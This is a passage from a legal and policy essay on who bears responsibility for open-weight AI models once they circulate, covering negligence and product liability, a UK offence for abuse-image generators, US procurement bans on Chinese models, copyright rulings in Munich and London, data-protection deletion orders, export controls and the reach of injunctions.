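In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an internet investigation company sold a woman's work address to a man who went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that such companies owe a duty of care to the people whose information they sell, because stalking is a foreseeable result. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court reasoned that too many others stood between the makers and the gunmen, and that the claimants had not shown that more careful marketing would have prevented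 the shootings.

An open-weight model that passes through several hands before a criminal uses it is more like the guns in *Hamilton*. Someone who uploads a model and advertises it for offensive hacking is closer to the seller in *Docusearch*, although people also use such models lawfully to test their own networks. Company A is somewhere between the two. If its own tests showed that fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, A would struggle to argue that later misuse was unforeseeable. Courts also consider what a defendant should have known, and this risk of fine-tuning is public knowledge, so choosing not to test might not protect A.

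Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Someone who loses their savings to a fraud written with A's model may have no negligence claim against A, even if the fraud was foreseeable.

Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer whose defective product contributes to an injury owes the injured person full compensation, even if a third party's act also contributed. A company that sells a product with a serious security flaw therefore can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw.

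### Models that are illegal to hold

Negligence and product liability normally require that somebody has suffered harm, but Britain has passed a law that makes it a crime just to possess certain models. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

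The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences what is already in force* explains that many of the Act's offences could not take effect until ministers made further regulations. The official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* was still labelled "Prospective" in late August, meaning that the section was not yet in force.

Once the offence takes effect, it will apply to private copies that no licence or takedown can reach, and prosecutors won't need the developer's help. They will have to show that someone made or adapted the model for this purpose. The training images, the file's name and the messages in which people shared it could be evidence. The offence probably doesn't cover an ordinary image model that could be misused in this way, unless someone has adapted it. Police will also have to find the file, most likely on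 a device seized for another reason.

### Models that government suppliers may not use

Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that use certain models. Section 1532 of the US defence budget law for 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) adds that a separate section requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. The Defense Department had 30 days to remove the banned AI from its own systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*.

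The ban also covers contractors working on defence contracts. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research or counterterrorism. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) expects that even subcontractors will have to certify compliance. A false certificate could breach the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss and rewards employees who report the fraud. An engineer who knows a renamed model's origin therefore has a financial reason to tell the government.

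The ban is harder to apply to derivatives. It also covers DeepSeek's "successor AI", but Freshfields warns that the scope of this term is uncertain. An American company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights could argue that it, not DeepSeek, developed the result. A cautious contractor would still avoid such a model, and would ask about tools like Cursor's Composer 2, which its programmers might use without knowing that Cursor built it on a Chinese model.

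The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further. Their report of 20 November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These recommendations don't bind anyone yet. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees examined where the models came from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquired them. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor.

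*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that removing the Chinese models once they were established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) bases this warning on experience with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. The foreword also says that replacing AI derivatives "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment. The comparison with Huawei may therefore exaggerate how long a company needs to replace a model it knows it has. It is more useful as a warning about renamed models inside other companies' products, which a buyer may not discover for years.

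*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a milder measure the administration has considered, which would make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear in mid-November whether the plan would go ahead. A disclosure rule would cost less than a ban, but a company can disclose only what it knows about its own software.

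### What a careful company can do

C's technicians could start by listing every model the hospital runs, including those inside products it bought. For each one, they should record the file's name and checksum, where and when the hospital got it, what data and equipment it can reach, and who is responsible for it. C can then search the list if the developer publishes a warning about B's upload.

C should also save the licence as it stood on the day of the download, because the page may change or disappear. The record should cover restrictions on use, conditions that depend on the company's size, and the courts that would hear a dispute. The think tank CEPA points to one of Tencent's AI licences, which forbids any use that "disrespects the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions", and says that disputes over these terms would go to Chinese courts. A hospital might accept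 these terms for an internal translation tool, but its lawyers should read them first.

To check a model's origin, C can compare its checksum with the one on the developer's official page. If the checksums differ, C can ask the uploader which model they started from and inspect the configuration file, which is how outsiders recognised DeepSeek V3 in Rakuten's model. For an important system, C could pay for one of the tests that compare weights. If C still cannot identify the source, it should not use the model for decisions about patients.

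Finally, C needs to have a replacement ready. It should test a second model on the same past cases, check that the hospital's software works with it, and decide how the emergency department would manage without either model. Cooley similarly recommends contingency plans for changes in licence terms, availability or regulation. After switching, C should keep the old file and its logs in secure storage because it may need them to defend a claim, unless an authority has ordered it to delete them.

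### The burden on people who obey the law

All this costs money, and neither user B nor a fraudster with a model on a laptop will do any of it. The cost is also harder for a small clinic to bear than for a large hospital group, and might push the clinic towards a hosted service that it would rather not depend on. Burdensome rules could also lead staff to use AI tools in secret.

These are good reasons to match the duties to the risk. A model that recommends doses needs an independent test of its origin, but one that drafts appointment letters hardly does. These reasons give weaker support for having no duties, because the dosing error in the example hurts a patient though no criminal is involved, and C is the last organisation that could have prevented it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues that each participant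 should answer for the decisions it controls. The essay compares this to drunk driving, where the law punishes the driver but many states can also hold a bar liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

Duties on C also affect B indirectly. B's upload can do little harm in hospitals that refuse files whose origin they can't establish. Fraudsters will still use it, and the police will have to deal with them under ordinary fraud law.

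## Court and government orders against a model already in circulation

A court or regulator may also object to the model itself, however carefully Hospital C uses it. A songwriter might prove that the model contains copyrighted lyrics, or a regulator might find that the developer trained it on patient records it had no right to use. Either could lead to an order that the developer stop using the model, delete it or restrict access to it. But Company A, user B and Hospital C would have taken no part in the case, and they would still have their copies.

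### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

Gorwa and Veale argue that hosting a model can mean hosting a memorised work. This depends on whether the weights contain a copy of that work, and courts in Munich and London disagreed on that question in rulings a week apart in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies that had used the lyrics of nine German songs as training data. According to the regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and it returned large parts of the lyrics. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long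 and complex. The court concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that this made the models themselves reproductions under copyright law. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

The court ordered the two companies to stop reproducing the lyrics in their models and in ChatGPT's answers without GEMA's consent. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. The order does not require them to delete or recall a model. OpenAI's appeal is pending, but GEMA can enforce the order in the meantime if it deposits security.

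In July 2026, the same court also ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. LG München I (2026) compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still counts as a copy. Suno argued that its model was too small to store its training data. The court replied that GEMA only had to prove that the model contained the six disputed songs, not all of its training data.

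GEMA had entered one prompt 176 times and submitted a single result for that song. Suno called this provocation, but the court thought that repeating an open-ended prompt does not steer the model towards a particular tune. GEMA still lost part of its case because of the repetition. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the court rejected one claim because it was not convinced that users could get the songs whenever they chose.

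In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a file can be an "article" and that downloading one can be importing it. But she held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy because they had never contained Getty's pictures. The weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, about 1/64,000 the size of the training collection.

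Taylor Wessing thinks the two courts differ mainly because the claimants proved different things. Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of its pictures, whereas GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. This seems right, since the size comparison shows only that a model cannot store everything, and it could still store a few works. A British claimant with evidence like GEMA's might therefore win.

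Some experts deny that models memorise at all, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*. They say a model holds only scattered fragments of information, which it assembles in response to a prompt. That objection is less convincing when a model reproduces several verses in response to a short question, because it must have a source for the words.

Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. On appeal, Getty argues that "making" a model includes copying the pictures used to train it. Carpmaels & Ransford agree, and point out that making a cake includes mixing the ingredients. But on that reading, an original textbook could be an infringing copy if its author had unlawfully photocopied other books while writing it.

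A High Court judge gave permission for Getty's appeal because of its "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear it in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*) and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of this for Germany. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court has asked it whether training a language model counts as reproduction and whether a chatbot's answers can infringe copyright, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, but the judges do not have to follow the advice.

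### What this means for others who store the same weights

The table shows how each approach would apply to other people with the same file.

| Who stores the weights | Munich rulings | *Getty* as it stands | If Getty wins its appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hub | A reproduction on German servers, if the model has memorised a work | No infringement without proof that the weights contain a copy | Could infringe by distributing the model, if it knows or should know the facts |
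| A company using the model internally | The same, even if nobody asks for the work | The same | Could infringe by importing or keeping the model, if it knows or should know the facts |
| A person at home | Possibly a reproduction, unless the private copying exception applies | The same | Importing for private use does not infringe |

A win for Getty would have the widest effect. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that, under Getty's argument, any generative model trained on unlicensed works could infringe when someone downloads it in the UK. A claimant would not need to find a memorised work in the weights.

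The Munich approach requires proof about each model. Suppose Hospital C is in Munich and its model has memorised a GEMA song that nobody at C has ever asked for. Under the *Suno* reasoning, the model file can still be a reproduction, even if extracting the song takes full access to the weights and special knowledge. An order against the developer doesn't bind C, so GEMA would have to sue C separately. It would also have to show that C's version still contains the song, because A's fine-tuning may have changed the model.

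If GEMA succeeded, a German court could order C to stop even if C had not been careless, but C would owe damages only if it had been at least negligent. German law also lets copyright owners demand that an infringer destroy the infringing copies it holds, unless this would be disproportionate. C could reasonably argue that destroying a medical tool over one song would be disproportionate.

A filter on the model's answers would not solve C's problem, because the song would still be in the weights. C could get a licence, switch to another model or move the file to a server outside Germany. German copyright applies only in Germany, which is probably why Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the first order as a ban on storing the lyrics on infrastructure there. Moving the file would help a hub less, because the court held that Suno infringed by offering its service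 to people in Germany, and GEMA could make a similar argument about a download page.

### Models trained on unlawfully used personal data

Data protection law can affect later users of a model more directly. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

The Board first asks whether the model still contains personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data, either from the weights or by querying the model, is insignificant. Regulators should consider every method people are reasonably likely to use. Anonymity is harder to show for an open-weight model, because anyone can study the weights directly and attack them for as long as they like.

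If the developer broke the law in training, the consequences depend on who uses the model and what it contains:

- If the developer itself uses a model that contains personal data, the regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first carry out an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully.
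- If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. Data protection law still applies to any personal data that users put into it.

As part of that assessment, a company should consider where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a violation. The Board expects more thorough checks where the risks to people are greater. C could not do even the basic checks, because it does not know who developed its model. A regulator could hold that against C, even though C had no part in the training.

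Regulators can fine a developer, restrict its use of data or order it to delete the unlawful part of a dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. A's and C's copies would remain, but a published finding would make it hard for them to claim that they had no reason to doubt the model. C would first have to discover that the finding concerned its renamed file. The law does not cover people who use a model purely for personal purposes.

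A ban on an AI service can have little effect on copies of the model behind it. In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order addressed DeepSeek's chatbot service, so it did not stop Italian companies from running R1 on their own servers.

### Orders to delete models in the United States

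The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with users' photos within 90 days.

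For these orders, it was enough that the company had obtained or used data deceptively and developed the model with them. The FTC did not have to show that the model had memorised anything. But the duty to delete applied only to that company, not to others who might have copies.

The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid came closer to reaching copies held by third parties. Rite Aid had used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models developed from them, and to tell any third party that had received the images or models to delete them too. A third party that refused would not itself have broken the order, so the FTC would have needed a separate case against it.

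This method works best when a company has supplied a model to only a few business partners. The FTC does not appear to have ordered anyone to delete a model whose weights were already public, and none of its orders is known to have removed copies from strangers' computers.

### Export controls on weights and on access

Governments can also restrict a model on grounds of national security. American export law requires a licence to send certain technology abroad, or to share it with foreign nationals inside the US. In January 2025, the Biden administration applied this requirement to model weights for the first time. Its rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

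The rule excluded published weights. The Commerce Department said the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks at the time. A licence requirement would also do little about a file that anyone abroad can already download. Restricting publication might also have raised a free speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the US Constitution protects source code as speech, although the government may still regulate what the code does. It is less clear that weights have the same protection, because nobody writes them.

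The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, as does the security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice. It never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the same administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has strong hacking abilities and weaker safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

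The suspension also cut off users who posed no obvious threat. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that cyber defenders in partner countries lost access too. On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

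It is debatable whether export law covers the use of a hosted model, since users receive answers, not the weights. But the order worked in practice because Anthropic or its partners could cut off any user's access to the servers running the model. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the government could still have restricted American cloud companies that ran the model for foreign customers, but not foreign companies with their own copies and hardware.

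Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to depend less on American AI. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer China's open models. Using this power often could therefore push foreign customers towards models that no government can switch off.

### Who has to obey an order

An American injunction binds the defendant, its employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps the defendant to break it. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an order requiring several people to remove defamatory posts from a website. The Seventh Circuit refused to enforce it against the website's operator, which had simply left the posts online. An order against a user who uploaded a model would probably not bind the hub that stores it either, unless the hub helped the user to upload it again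 under another name.

The developer could also sue the hub, if it has grounds to. EU copyright law makes this easier, because courts can issue orders against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe, even if the intermediary has done nothing wrong. English courts have used a similar power to make internet providers block piracy websites. A court could order a hub to remove every file with a particular checksum, though this would miss altered copies. English courts can also issue orders against "persons unknown", which might cover B. B would probably ignore the order, but the developer could show it to the hub.

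German courts generally apply an injunction to a defendant's later acts if they are essentially the same as the prohibited act. OpenAI therefore could not avoid the first Munich order just by renaming GPT-4o. But the order would not bind Company A if A had made its own version of the model.

### Orders that cross borders

In the *Suno* case, the Munich court also forbade copying in the US. It applied American copyright law to Suno's training there and rejected the company's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Reed Smith explains that GEMA could bring this claim only because German law gives collecting societies, but not photographers or record labels, a special right to combine their claims in one court.

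GEMA may have trouble enforcing that part of the order, which Suno can still appeal. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so the threat of a fine depends on what Suno has in Germany. At the time of the ruling, it had users there and stored its model on an outside company's German servers. A company that only publishes weights from abroad may have neither. In 2022, France's privacy regulator fined the American face recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete French residents' data. The following year, the regulator fined Clearview another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it had complied.

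Intermediaries with offices in many countries are easier to reach, but their home courts may protect them. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a Canadian company accused a former distributor of using its trade secrets to make a competing product. The distributor left the province and kept selling online in breach of court orders. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google, which had done nothing wrong, remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the US.

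A Canadian court could similarly order an American hub to delete B's upload everywhere. If the hub had staff or customers in Canada, it would probably remove the file at least for visitors there. It might refuse to remove the file for everyone else if an American court would protect the hub from the order.
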